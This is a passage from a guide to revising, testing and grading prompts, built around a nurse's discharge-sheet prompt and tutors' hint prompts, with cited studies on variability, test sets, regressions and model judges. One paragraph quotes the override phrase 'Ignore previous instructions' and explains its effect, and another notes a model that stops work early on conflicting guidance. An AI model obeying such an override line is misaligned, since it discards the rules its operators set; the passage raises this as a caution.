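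| Version | What the tutor changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote a first draft. It gave the model 20 years of teaching experience and described students who were learning English and had ADHD and severe learning disabilities. It asked for encouraging hints of under ten words per step, and noted that these students were historically marginalised. |
| 2 | Removed the ten-word limit and the line about marginalisation, and asked for "enthusiastic" hints. |
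| 3 and 4 | Nothing. The tutor ran the same text again. |
| 5 | Shortened the description of the students to "special education students". |
| 6 (final) | Asked for emojis in each hint. |

Running the same text three times was good practice, whether or not the tutor meant it as a test, because it shows how much the hints vary by chance. Version 2 was a less useful experiment because it made three changes at once, and any of them could have made a hint better or worse. The tutor later complained that attempts to simplify the hints sometimes made them too long. Deleting the ten-word limit may have caused this, and a note of what each version changed would have made that easy to spot.

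The final prompt doesn't suit the textbook's readers, because a college student stuck on an algebra problem has little use for emoji-filled hints written for children in special education. Reza and colleagues write that this tutor finalised a prompt for a college-level audience, but the final version in their appendix still mentions special education students. The tutor said in an interview that other people's prompts had been a reminder of who the book was for, so the lesson prompts that followed may have been better.

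The revisions probably improved the hints for the students the tutor had in mind. Checking the prompt against a written requirement that named the audience might have exposed the mistake. Reading more output would not have, because the output matched the prompt. Others had the same difficulty. Only four of the ten final prompts mention college, and one tells the model to explain mathematical terms as if to seven-year-olds.

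That last line came from a tutor who had made a much cleaner comparison. The tutor asked for an explanation suitable for a seven-year-old, then changed only the age, to ten, and the output became more complex. The new age was the likely cause, but it was still the wrong age for the book.

### Telling an improvement from a lucky run

Comparing one output from before a revision with one from after can mislead a prompt's author, even when only one line has changed, because output also varies between runs of the same prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, a 2026 paper on repeated sampling, separated the sources of variation in models' output. The prompt accounted for 36% of the differences in originality and the choice of model for 41%. Depending on the measure, between 10% and 34% of the variation came from rerunning the same model on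 the same prompt.

One practitioner interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times before she had software access to the model.

How much the variation matters depends on the task. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), the model MiniMax-M2 attempted the same programming contests three times, and its average rating fell from 1832 on the first run to 1503 on the second and 1483 on the third. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), models answered whole sets of exam questions five times, and their accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 0.6 percentage points. But average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change. Each of the nurse's patients gets only one sheet, so the variation that matters for them is in single outputs.

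The rarer a fault is, the more reruns it takes to check whether a change has fixed it. If the fault appears in a share *f* of outputs, the chance that *n* runs all come out clean is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Suppose the line about normal swelling appears in 20% of sheets, and the nurse makes a change that has no effect on it. One run will still look fine 80% of the time. Five runs will all look fine 33% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to bring this below 5%. If the line appeared in half of all sheets, five runs would be enough, since they would all look fine only 3% of the time.

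Authors can't count on a setting to remove the variation. Lowering the temperature used to reduce it, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) warns that the same model and prompt may also do better at some times than at others. An author who compares today's outputs with last Tuesday's could mistake such a shift for the effect of new wording.

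People can also revise a prompt at length without changing anything that matters. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) tested participants' finished prompts on 20 questions set aside beforehand. Among people who revised in the ordinary way, the new prompt changed the outcome on an average of 3.25 questions, and four participants' prompts changed none. The average was 4.25 among people using a tool that had them build up a set of test cases as they worked, but the difference could be due to chance.

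### Which advice on wording still holds

Much of the advice in circulation dates from 2023, when models needed more help. Users have since adjusted to better models. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving the model to infer it. Leaving the action unstated is riskier in standing instructions than in a chat, where the user can correct a wrong guess.

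The best current guidance comes from the companies that make the models. They can test their advice on a large scale, but they rarely publish the measurements, and the advice applies to their own products. The table compares common advice from 2023 with the companies' guides and the research.

| Advice from 2023 | Does it hold for 2025 and 2026 models? |
|---|---|
| Include examples of good output | Yes. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. |
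| Be specific, and explain why a rule exists | Yes. Anthropic advises authors to replace "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a speech program will read the text aloud. |
| Say what to do, not what to avoid | Partly. It works well for format, but important limits also need a prohibition. |
| Give the model a role | For tone and focus, yes. It does not reliably improve accuracy. |
| Be polite | Unpredictable. It helps on some questions and hurts on others. |
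| Write important rules in capitals | Often not. Anthropic recommends softer wording, because models that respond strongly to a system prompt can apply an emphatic rule too often. |
| Tell the model to think step by step | Rarely. Many current models reason without a prompt, and Anthropic warns that some may decline a request to write out their reasoning. |
| Spell out the whole procedure | Less than before. Describing the result often works better. |

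*The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about roles as Basil and colleagues, and adds that their effect on accuracy varies with the model and the task. Three of the ten PromptHive tutors told their model it had 20 years of experience, which probably did little to improve the mathematics. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 1* that it was hard to know in advance whether politeness would help with a particular question.

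OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises describing the result and reports that shorter prompts of this kind usually work better than long lists of steps. Domain experts should apply this advice selectively. The nurse can delete "first read the notes, then plan the sheet", because a current model will do that anyway, but should keep the instruction to compare the admission and discharge medication lists, because it contains nursing knowledge.

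Old lines in a prompt can also become harmful when the model changes. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely by default, and advises authors to revisit instructions such as "be concise". On a discharge sheet, that instruction might now make the model leave out an explanation the patient needs. Newer models may also react more strongly to contradictions. OpenAI reports that unclear or conflicting guidance can make GPT-6 Astra pause and stop work early. One PromptHive tutor's prompt opened with "Ignore previous instructions", a phrase people use to try to get around a chatbot's rules. If a tool puts its own formatting rules before the author's text, a model that took this line literally would discard those rules.

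Treating the model as a person hindered the cooking participants, yet Anthropic now tells prompt writers to think of Claude as a brilliant new employee who lacks context. It also suggests showing the prompt to a colleague to check whether they could follow it. With a current model, it is a good habit to write instructions as clearly as one would for a new colleague, but it is still a mistake to judge the model by one good answer, as one might judge a colleague.

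### A procedure for revising

The following steps put these findings together. They need no special software, only a document for old versions and some patience.

1. Save the current prompt with the date and the name of the model.
2. Write down the fault in a sentence, and keep the output that shows it. Check whether the requirement that it breaks is actually in the prompt.
3. Change one thing. If the fault could have two causes, make two versions and test them separately.
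4. Run the old and new versions on the same input, at least five times each and in the same sitting. Start a new conversation for every run, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
5. Put the outputs side by side and count how many show the fault. If possible, ask a colleague to shuffle them first, because people tend to favour the version they have just written.
6. Run the new version on a few inputs that the old one handled well.
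7. Keep the new version if it is clearly better and has broken nothing. Otherwise, go back to the old one and record what failed.

Suppose the nurse finds the swelling line in three of five sheets from the old prompt and one of five from the new. Two equally faulty prompts could produce this difference by chance. If both had a 40% chance of including the line, the new one would include it in at least two fewer sheets about one time in six. The nurse should run each version another ten times before deciding, and for a line this dangerous should keep revising until it stops appearing altogether. Software can automate these repeated runs. *LLMbench* (2026), for example, presents a tool that runs one prompt between three and 20 times and reports how much the outputs differ.

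Rerunning the prompt on one patient's notes can't show how it will handle other patients. The nurse needs a proper test set for that. The full procedure isn't worth the trouble on a first draft, when half the requirements may be missing and large rewrites are quicker. It becomes worthwhile once the prompt mostly works, because a careless change could then break the parts that work. The saved versions are also useful when the model changes, since the nurse may need to restore a deleted line.

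## Testing a prompt before release

A test set is a saved collection of inputs on which the author runs every version of a prompt. Professionals often work without a proper one. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* describes how five people who build AI applications in industry test their prompts. Their test sets were often just lists of examples in a shared document. On one team, three developers typed in roughly 100 queries and settled on the system prompt if the results looked good. On another, staff could review outputs properly only about once a month.

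### Building the test set

The nurse can start with the list of requirements and ask, for each one, what kind of notes would make the model break it. The table gives an example of each kind of case the test set needs, assuming the hospital also lets patients ask questions about their sheet in a chat window.

| Kind of case | Example | What the output must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | A hip replacement with complete notes and five common medicines | Meet every requirement |
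| Rare but serious | A patient on a blood thinner, with ibuprofen on the admission list only | Leave ibuprofen out of the patient's instructions and name it under "For the nurse" |
| Missing input | No discharge medication list | Put MEDICATION LIST MISSING at the top |
| Contradictory input | Two different doses of the same painkiller on the discharge list | Not yet decided |
| A user who wants what the prompt forbids | A patient who asks for the third time to hear that a swollen calf is normal | Give no reassurance and tell the patient to phone the ward at once |

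The case with contradictory doses has no right answer yet because the prompt doesn't cover it. The nurse has to decide how the sheet should handle the two doses, then add a requirement to the prompt. Test cases often reveal gaps like this, which is a good reason to write them early.

In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) also recommends testing with inputs that look alike but need different answers, such as return requests from a customer whose item is damaged and one who has changed their mind. The nurse could use two copies of the same notes, only one of which includes an order limiting how far the patient may bend the hip. A prompt that makes the model include the limit every time would pass with that copy and fail with the other.

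The swollen-calf case has to be a whole conversation, because a chatbot may refuse the first request but comply with the third. For routine cases, real notes with the identifying details removed are better than invented ones, which tend to be too tidy. Colleagues who remember near misses are a good source of rare cases. Any failure found later should go into the set, with a note of where it came from.

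Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run after every change. That is realistic when software checks the outputs, but the nurse would need two hours to read 60 sheets at two minutes each. A sensible compromise is to run a dozen varied cases after each change and the full set before a release.

### Keeping some cases aside

A prompt nearly always does better on the cases its author used to revise it than on new ones. One reason is the manual overfitting described earlier, in which the author adds lines that suit those particular cases. Another is luck. Suppose the nurse writes ten versions that would each succeed with 80% of real patients, and tries them all on the same 20 cases. If the failures fall at random, the best version will pass between 18 and 19 cases on average. Its success rate will appear to be about 93%, although it is no better than the other nine.

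The remedy is to set aside about a third of the cases at the start, including some of every kind, and to run them only when the prompt seems finished. Near-copies must stay in the same set, because the nurse learns little from a held-out case if a near-copy helped shape the prompt. If the nurse changes the prompt because a held-out case failed, that case has also shaped the prompt, so it should move to the working set and a new case should replace it.

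### How many tests are enough

The formula for reruns on one input also works for a set of different cases. Suppose a fault would appear in a share *p* of the prompt's outputs in real use. If the tests are independent, meaning one result doesn't affect the chances of another, the fault will appear in none of *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears in 10% of outputs, the probability that three tests all fail to show it is 0.9³, or about 73%.

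To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the nurse needs the probability of missing it to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a 10% fault rate, the result is 28.4, so the nurse needs 29 tests. For rare faults, 3 divided by *p* gives nearly the same answer and is easy to work out in one's head.

| Share of outputs with the fault | Chance that 3 tests miss it | Chance that 30 tests miss it | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it |
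|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 21% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 74% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 97% | 2,995 |

If 29 tests show no faults, that is therefore good evidence against a fault that affects 10% of sheets or more. But a fault that affects 2% of sheets would be absent from all 29 more than half the time, and on a ward that discharges 50 patients a week it would affect about one patient's sheet every week. The calculation also assumes that whoever reads the outputs notices the fault when it appears.

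Showing that one version is slightly better than another can take even more tests. Commey estimates that 400 to 600 cases per version give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in pass rate at 95% confidence. The standard formula gives a similar number for prompts that pass more than 90% of cases, but about 1,560 per version when the pass rate is near 50%. Running both versions on the same cases usually reduces the number needed.

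Experts who know where to look for a rare fault can often find it with far fewer tests than random sampling would need. Suppose the model mishandles every patient who is on a blood thinner and took ibuprofen before admission, and that these are 1% of patients. The nurse would need 299 tests with randomly chosen patients to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, and few experts will read that many outputs. A single test written for a patient with this combination of drugs would reveal it.

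### When test cases don't resemble real use

Hunting for faults in this way produces a test set that differs from the requests made on the ward. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing. Debug testing looks for failures to fix, so it deliberately favours hard cases. Acceptance testing estimates how often the system will fail in ordinary use, so its cases must match how often each kind of request occurs (the "operational profile"). Zhao compares debug testing to a driving lesson, where the instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to a driving test.

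The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ applies to acceptance testing, and it works only if the author draws the test cases from the same mix as real use. Otherwise, *p* is the fault's frequency in a different mix. If all the nurse's test notes come from planned operations, but the fault appears only after emergency admissions, even 299 clean tests provide no evidence about it. Authors easily make this mistake when they invent the inputs themselves, and researchers have measured a gap between what educators test and what students later type.

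The mix of questions a user asks can affect accuracy more than the choice of model. Zhao cites a study in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. By simple weighting, a user would get about 87% right answers if nine-tenths of their questions were the first kind, and about 59% if the proportions were reversed.

A count of faults is just as misleading. Zhao cites a study of large IBM programs in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

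An author who knows roughly how common each kind of case is can correct for a lopsided test set by weighting the failure rates. Suppose the prompt fails one of 40 routine cases (2.5%) and five of 20 rare ones (25%). The raw failure rate is six in 60, or 10%. If only 2% of real patients are like the rare cases, the estimated failure rate on the ward is 0.98 × 2.5% + 0.02 × 25%, or about 3%. This estimate is rough because there are so few test cases, and the nurse should still fix the failures on rare cases if they are dangerous.

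The formula also fails when the tests aren't independent. If thirty sets of notes are made by changing the names and ages in three originals, the ten versions of each original may all pass or all fail together. In the worst case, the thirty tests are only as informative as three, which have a 73% chance of missing a fault that occurs in 10% of cases.

### Regressions

A regression is a fault that a change introduces or reintroduces into something that used to work. Prompts are prone to regressions because every line is part of the input for every output, so a line added to fix one problem can affect answers unrelated to that problem.

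Commey measured this with two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three tasks with 30 cases each. In the data extraction task, the model had to return facts in JSON, a strict format that other programs can read. In the cited answers task, it had to answer from supplied sources and cite them. The third task tested whether it followed instructions such as how many bullet points to write. A case passed only if the output met every automatic check. Commey then made several changes that looked like improvements: adding generic rules to the request, using a fuller system prompt, and adding general guidance to keep to each task's own format and sources. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed.

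| Model and task | Basic prompt | Generic rules added | Fuller system prompt | Guidance written to avoid conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, data extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, cited answers | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama, data extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, cited answers | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |

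The generic rules raised Qwen's score on data extraction from 4 to 22 but cut its score on cited answers from 26 to 9. Someone who added the rules to improve extraction, and tested only extraction, would have released a prompt that made cited answers much worse. With the same rules, Llama's score on cited answers rose from 19 to 22, so a result from one model doesn't reliably predict the result from another. Both models scored lower on cited answers even with the guidance written to avoid conflicts.

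Differences of three or four cases in this table could easily be chance, but a drop from 26 to 9 is too large. Even so, the experiment shows only that regressions happen, not how common they are. Commey ran each case once and made some from templates, so the cases are not fully independent. The models are small and old by current standards. The citation checks looked for citation marks and expected words, so an accurate answer in the wrong format would fail. Extraction improved so much partly because the basic prompt did poorly, often producing JSON wrapped in other text. Commey wrote all the prompts, cases and checks, and says that independent ones would be a stronger test.

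The total score can hide a regression. If a change to the prompt fixes five cases and breaks five others, the total stays the same, but the broken cases may be the dangerous ones. After each change, the nurse should list the cases that used to pass and now fail. This list is also useful when the model changes but the prompt doesn't.

### Flip rate

Even an edit that leaves the meaning alone can change the answers. A colleague may tidy the nurse's sentences, or the hospital may fit them into its own template. The flip rate measures how much this matters. It is the share of answers that change when someone paraphrases the prompt:

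flip rate = answers that differ from the original prompt's answer / (number of cases × number of paraphrases)

With 50 cases and three paraphrases there are 150 comparisons. If 12 answers differ, the flip rate is 8%.

Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, measured flip rates on three tasks with medical records. The model had to decide whether a patient's chart supported a clinician's request, whether another model's response to such a request was correct, or which subtype of multiple sclerosis a note recorded. The researchers work for Century Health, which runs a system for this kind of work. Their software rewrote each prompt over several rounds, aiming either for accuracy alone or equally for accuracy and a low flip rate. They used 50 cases and three paraphrases per prompt, and repeated each experiment three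 times.

When the software optimized only for accuracy, flip rates ranged from 7% to 45%. The highest was for OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B, which changed nearly half its judgements of other models' responses when the prompt's wording changed. Accuracy was a poor guide to stability. On multiple sclerosis subtypes, GPT-OSS-20B was more accurate than Claude Haiku 4.5 (87% against 83%) but had a higher flip rate (17% against 7%). In another test, different prompts for the same model could have similar accuracy but very different flip rates.

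Aiming for stability as well lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, though some changes were tiny. The largest drop was for Llama 4 Maverick on the question about charts, from 31% to 4%. Its accuracy also fell, from 63% to 53%, which is close to guessing on a yes-or-no question if the two answers are equally common. A prompt that made the model answer "yes" to everything would have a flip rate of zero, so a low flip rate is useful only if accuracy doesn't fall. GPT-OSS-20B improved slightly on both measures in the task on multiple sclerosis subtypes.

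These figures depend on the paraphrases, which a model wrote. Real edits by colleagues may differ more. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also didn't study whether a lower flip rate makes care safer. Anyone measuring a flip rate should also run the original prompt twice, because some answers change between runs even when the wording doesn't.

Because the nurse's sheets are free text, no two will match exactly, so the nurse would have to count something definite, such as how many sheets tell the patient to phone about a swollen calf. If that number changes with the wording, the instruction probably needs to be clearer.

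### Cases the author would not think of

Asking a model for typical inputs is an easy way to get more test cases, but it finds very few faults. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* tested this on moderating online comments, using simulated moderators with fixed rules to decide which of the model's answers were wrong. Only 3% of the typical comments led to a wrong answer, compared with 50% when the request was for comments that would make the model fail. The paper's own method, which looks for inputs that the current prompt leaves ambiguous, reached 64%. A nurse can use this method without special software by pasting the prompt into a chat and asking what kinds of patient notes its rules don't clearly cover.

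The researchers built their method into a tool that develops the test set and the prompt together. When the user marks an answer as wrong, the tool asks for the reason and generates three similar inputs to check whether it applies to them too. It then suggests a change to the prompt and runs the new version on every saved case.

Sixteen students in South Korea wrote moderation rules to match their own judgement, using this tool and a plain prompt editor for up to ten minutes each. Their test sets averaged 14.2 cases with the tool and 7.9 with the editor. About 52% of the cases exposed a wrong answer at some point with the tool, compared with 27% with the editor. The students then labelled 20 real comments they hadn't seen while writing. The prompts written with the tool agreed with these labels better, with an F1 score of 0.69 against 0.56. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a prompt misses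 bad comments or flags good ones.

This result is encouraging, and the study is one of the few to check prompts on held-out cases. However, the tool also suggested wording for the prompt, so the larger test sets may not explain the gain. The students had all studied AI or gained similar experience, and they judged everyday comments, which doesn't require professional knowledge.

*Botender* generates cases meant to provoke disagreement. It is a tool with which members of an online community write instructions for a shared chatbot. Software looks for three weaknesses in the instructions:

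- ambiguous phrases, such as "inappropriate language"
- narrow wording, such as a list of banned words that misses similar ones
- rules that could harm the community, for instance by putting off newcomers

For each weakness, the tool writes a message that should expose it, gets the bot's reply, and keeps the case only if the reply shows the weakness. Members vote on whether each reply is good, and the tool reruns the saved cases whenever someone edits the instructions.

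In an online study, 90 people compared five of these provocations with five ordinary generated tests of the same instructions, without knowing which were which. Most said the provocations revealed more ways to improve the bot. Then 31 members of six communities used Botender for five days and saved 800 cases. Software had generated 95% of these, and 59% of edits to the bots responded to a specific case. The 95% partly reflects the design, since the tool displays generated cases automatically, saves any that a member votes on, and requires at least one vote before an edit. The participants were also paid, and had to create or edit a proposal every day. They rated the cases as very helpful, but nobody measured whether the cases improved the bots' behavior.

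Botender's bots answer one message at a time, so its test cases can't reveal faults that develop over a conversation. Such faults matter a great deal in a tutoring chatbot, and teachers find it laborious to test for them by hand. Jin, Yoo and colleagues (2024), in *TeachTune*, watched five science teachers test a tutor by playing the student. The teachers typically exchanged about 15 messages and tended to play different kinds of student in one conversation, such as a shy one and an active one. Two said they hadn't thought of testing each kind separately.

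TeachTune lets a teacher test an AI tutor on simulated students. The teacher ticks the facts the student already knows and rates the student's motivation, confidence, stress and commitment. A model then plays the student in a conversation with the tutor, and software updates the list of known facts as the tutor explains things.

Jin and colleagues had 30 science teachers build and test AI tutors. Some teachers could test with simulated students, while others had only direct chat and single-message tests. Those with simulated students checked a wider range of student traits and reported a lower workload. Both effects were large, with the choice of tool accounting for about 30% of the variation in range and 40% in workload. Checking more kinds of student should help a teacher find more faults, but it doesn't prove that the resulting tutor is better.

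The value of this method also depends on how realistic the simulated students are. Ten teachers read conversations with them and guessed their settings, with a median error of 5% for knowledge and 10% for traits. But the conversations included interviews in which the simulated students answered direct questions about their traits, which made guessing easier. The result also shows only that the simulated students matched teachers' expectations, which may differ from how real students behave.

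In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared simulated students with real ones, using online conversations between human tutors and middle school students working on maths problems. A model read each conversation up to a certain point and wrote the student's next message, which the researchers compared with the student's actual message.

Models that were only prompted to act as a student imitated real students poorly. They made the same kind of move as the real student, such as answering or asking for information, only 50% to 58% of the time. When the real student made a mistake, the models made the same one at most 3% of the time. This rose to 19% when the prompt included a summary of how that student behaved in the conversation. Small models trained on real conversations matched the kind of move up to 68% of the time, but were also poor at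 reproducing mistakes.

The models prompted to act as students gave too many correct answers, asked for information too often and rarely went off topic. They also wrote too much. When one tutor asked whether a student was happy to enter an answer, the real student wrote "yes", while a model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." Three people who had taught or tutored maths judged a sample of the messages and found broadly the same pattern.

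This test was demanding, because two real students would often write different messages at the same point, and nobody knows how high a perfect simulation would score. Scarlatos and colleagues also used only maths conversations and didn't test TeachTune, which gives the model more detail about what a student knows. But their results suggest that teachers are likely to miss faults that don't show up with a polite, articulate and usually correct student. The same tutor may still be useless to a student who types "idk" or has an unusual misconception.

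Simulated students are therefore much better for debug testing than for acceptance testing. If a tutor gives away the answer to a simulated student, the teacher has found a fault worth fixing, provided a real student could plausibly write those messages. A hundred conversations with simulated students without a fault are much weaker evidence, and shouldn't count towards the 299 tests for a 1% fault. Teachers can make their tests more realistic by adding wrong answers from old homework and short messages that real students have sent. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend thorough trials with real students before any wide release.

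## Defining good output and grading it at scale

Every test in the previous section needs someone to decide whether an output passes. At two minutes a sheet, grading 299 sheets would take the nurse about ten hours, and the nurse would have to grade again after the next change to the prompt. Many teams therefore use a model judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's outputs. This requires a written standard for the judge to apply and a way for the expert to check that its grades match their own.

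### From a judgement to a list of criteria

A criterion is a statement that is either true or false of a given output. "The sheet is safe" is a poor criterion, because two nurses could reasonably disagree about the same sheet. "The sheet names no medicine that is missing from the discharge list" is better, since anyone with the list can check it. When a sheet feels wrong, the nurse can find the criterion by asking exactly what they would cross out or add. Most of the other criteria come from the nurse's full list of requirements, including those left out of the prompt.

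In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) had five dietitians and five maths teachers each write criteria for judging answers to three requests in their field. Each expert then read three models' answers to each request and revised the criteria. Before reading any answers, the experts drew mainly on professional knowledge. For example, one dietitian wanted only cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein.

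After reading the answers, the experts wrote or revised about as many criteria as they had written beforehand. Some dealt with errors they hadn't foreseen. When an answer recommended diets that one dietitian considered harmful, the dietitian added a criterion ruling out the paleo diet and carb cycling. The dietitians wrote no criteria on whether answers were easy to understand until they had read some, and then wrote an average of 4.2.

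Szymanski and colleagues gave the same job to five models. The models' criteria were more generic and mostly described what was already in the request or the answer. One model's criteria required an answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. A model's list is a reasonable place to start, but an expert has to correct it. Ten people who had used a dietitian or tutor also took part. They cared more about layout and plain language, so the nurse should show the list to a patient too.

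### How EvalGen works

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool called EvalGen that helps people write criteria and turn them into automatic graders. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt under test and proposes criteria in ordinary language. The user edits them, and chooses whether a short program or a model judge should check each one.
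2. GPT-4 writes several candidate graders for each criterion. Each returns a pass or a fail.
3. While the candidates run on all the outputs, the user marks a sample of outputs good or bad. The tool alternates between outputs that seem likely to be bad and outputs that seem fine.
4. For each criterion, the tool keeps the candidate that best matches the user's grades.
5. A report card shows how well the chosen graders match those grades overall.

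The match depends on two numbers. Coverage (*C*) is the share of bad outputs that at least one grader fails. The false failure rate (*F*) is the share of good outputs that at least one grader fails. EvalGen combines them into one score:

alignment = 2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + (1 − F))

Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen on two tasks, using 16 of their own grades for each. In one, GPT-3.5 wrote product descriptions. EvalGen's four graders caught 73% of the bad ones, while nine graders from a fully automatic tool caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. In the other task, GPT-3.5 extracted facts from conversations between doctors and patients. Both tools caught only a third of the bad outputs and wrongly failed a tenth of the good ones. Current models would probably do better, but the second task shows that graders built this way can still miss most faults.

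### Criteria drift

The researchers then watched nine people use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The nine were engineers, scientists, executives or consultants who built products with language models. Their task was to write graders for a prompt that picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. Eight liked the criteria the tool proposed, but the participants disagreed about whether the finished graders matched their own grades, with answers ranging from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

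The scores were low mainly because participants were still changing their minds about what they wanted. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. They also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to pass outputs if most of the items were proper nouns. Another participant couldn't decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike", and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant gave a bad grade to an output they thought was good, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

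Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle all the criteria before grading outputs, because people need criteria to grade but discover them through grading. Their study of nine developers working on someone else's tweets is weak evidence about nurses, who start with much firmer standards. But the dietitians and maths teachers also changed their lists of criteria after reading answers, so professional knowledge doesn't seem to prevent such changes.

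This complicates any plan that fixes the standard before measuring. Suppose a hospital approves a list of criteria in January and tests the prompt against it in March. If it keeps the January list, the tests will miss any kind of fault the nurses have noticed since. If it updates the list, it can no longer compare the March results with earlier ones. A model judge adjusted to match the January grades will also keep applying the January standard.

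An apparent improvement in output can partly reflect a change in the graders' judgment. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea, written by a human, appeared in both rounds without the participants knowing. Their two ratings of it were only moderately consistent, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

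Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted a model judge to match the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher out of 10, but that gain was too small to mean much, because the average rating of the unchanged idea also rose, by 0.44 points. The gain disappeared once they subtracted each person's shift. The rise of 0.44 could itself be chance, so the study is better evidence that ratings are noisy than that standards change over time.

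### Regrading and keeping a record

Specialists can change their criteria as they go, provided they regrade earlier outputs each time. Suppose 18 of 20 sheets from the old version of the nurse's prompt passed. While reading sheets from a new version, the nurse realises that every sheet should say when to remove the dressing, and adds this as a criterion. The new version passes on 16 of 20, which looks worse. But when the nurse regrades the old sheets, five of the 18 that passed now fail because they don't mention the dressing. The new version is therefore better, with 16 passes to the old version's 13.

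This works only if the nurse has kept the old outputs. It is also much quicker if they graded each criterion separately, because they then need to check only the criterion that changed. If they gave the whole sheet a single thumbs up or down, they would have to reread everything.

For each change, the nurse should record the date, the old and new wording, the output that prompted it and how many earlier grades it altered. *LLJ Cards* (2026) offers a template for documenting a model judge, with questions about what the criteria are meant to measure and how the user validated any new ones. Developers who build tests from the criteria will also need this record.

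The record also helps show whether a changed criterion reflects learning or a lowered standard. The nurse who adds the line about dressings has learned something about good sheets. A nurse who sees that the model often omits doses, and decides that doses are optional, has fitted the standard to the model. The two participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have done the same. One way to check is to ask whether the nurse would accept the omission from a new colleague. If weakening a criterion could seriously harm a patient, a second clinician should agree to the change first.

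### Calibrating a model judge

Calibrating a judge means comparing its grades with an expert's and revising its instructions until the grades match well enough. The expert first grades perhaps 100 outputs on each criterion. The judge's prompt should state one criterion, explain what counts as failing it and include a few borderline examples with the expert's grade and reason. The expert then runs the judge on some of the graded outputs and reviews every output where their grades differ. The judge may be wrong, the criterion may be unclear, or the expert may have missed something.

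The expert should keep the other graded outputs for a final check, because a judge's prompt can overfit like any other. The expert should also repeat the comparison whenever the criteria or the judge's model changes. A program is better than a judge for anything it can count, such as words.

The share of outputs on which the expert and the judge agree can be a badly misleading measure of success. If the nurse fails 10 of 100 sheets and the judge passes all 100, they agree on 90% of the sheets even though the judge has caught no faults.

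Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of outputs on which the nurse and the judge agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each graded at random but kept their own pass rate. The nurse passes 90% of sheets and the judge passes 100%, so pₒ = 0.9 and pₑ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Kappa is therefore (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0, so the judge does no better than chance. A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement.

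The table adds two other judges that grade the same 100 sheets.

| Judge | Faults caught | Good sheets wrongly failed | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% | 0 |
| Lenient | 5 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 95% | 0.64 |
| Strict | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 89% | 0.53 |

The strict judge has the lowest agreement of the three and a lower kappa than the lenient one, but it is probably the best for discharge sheets. It misses two faulty sheets where the lenient judge misses five, though a nurse has to read nine good sheets unnecessarily. Kappa gives no extra weight to missing a faulty sheet, which is the more dangerous mistake, so the nurse should always look at the share of faulty sheets caught and the share of good sheets wrongly failed.

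Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly every output is good. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of human raters gave identical scores to 97% of conversations on one measure, yet kappa was −0.01. Over 90% of the conversations had the top score, so the few disagreements determined kappa.
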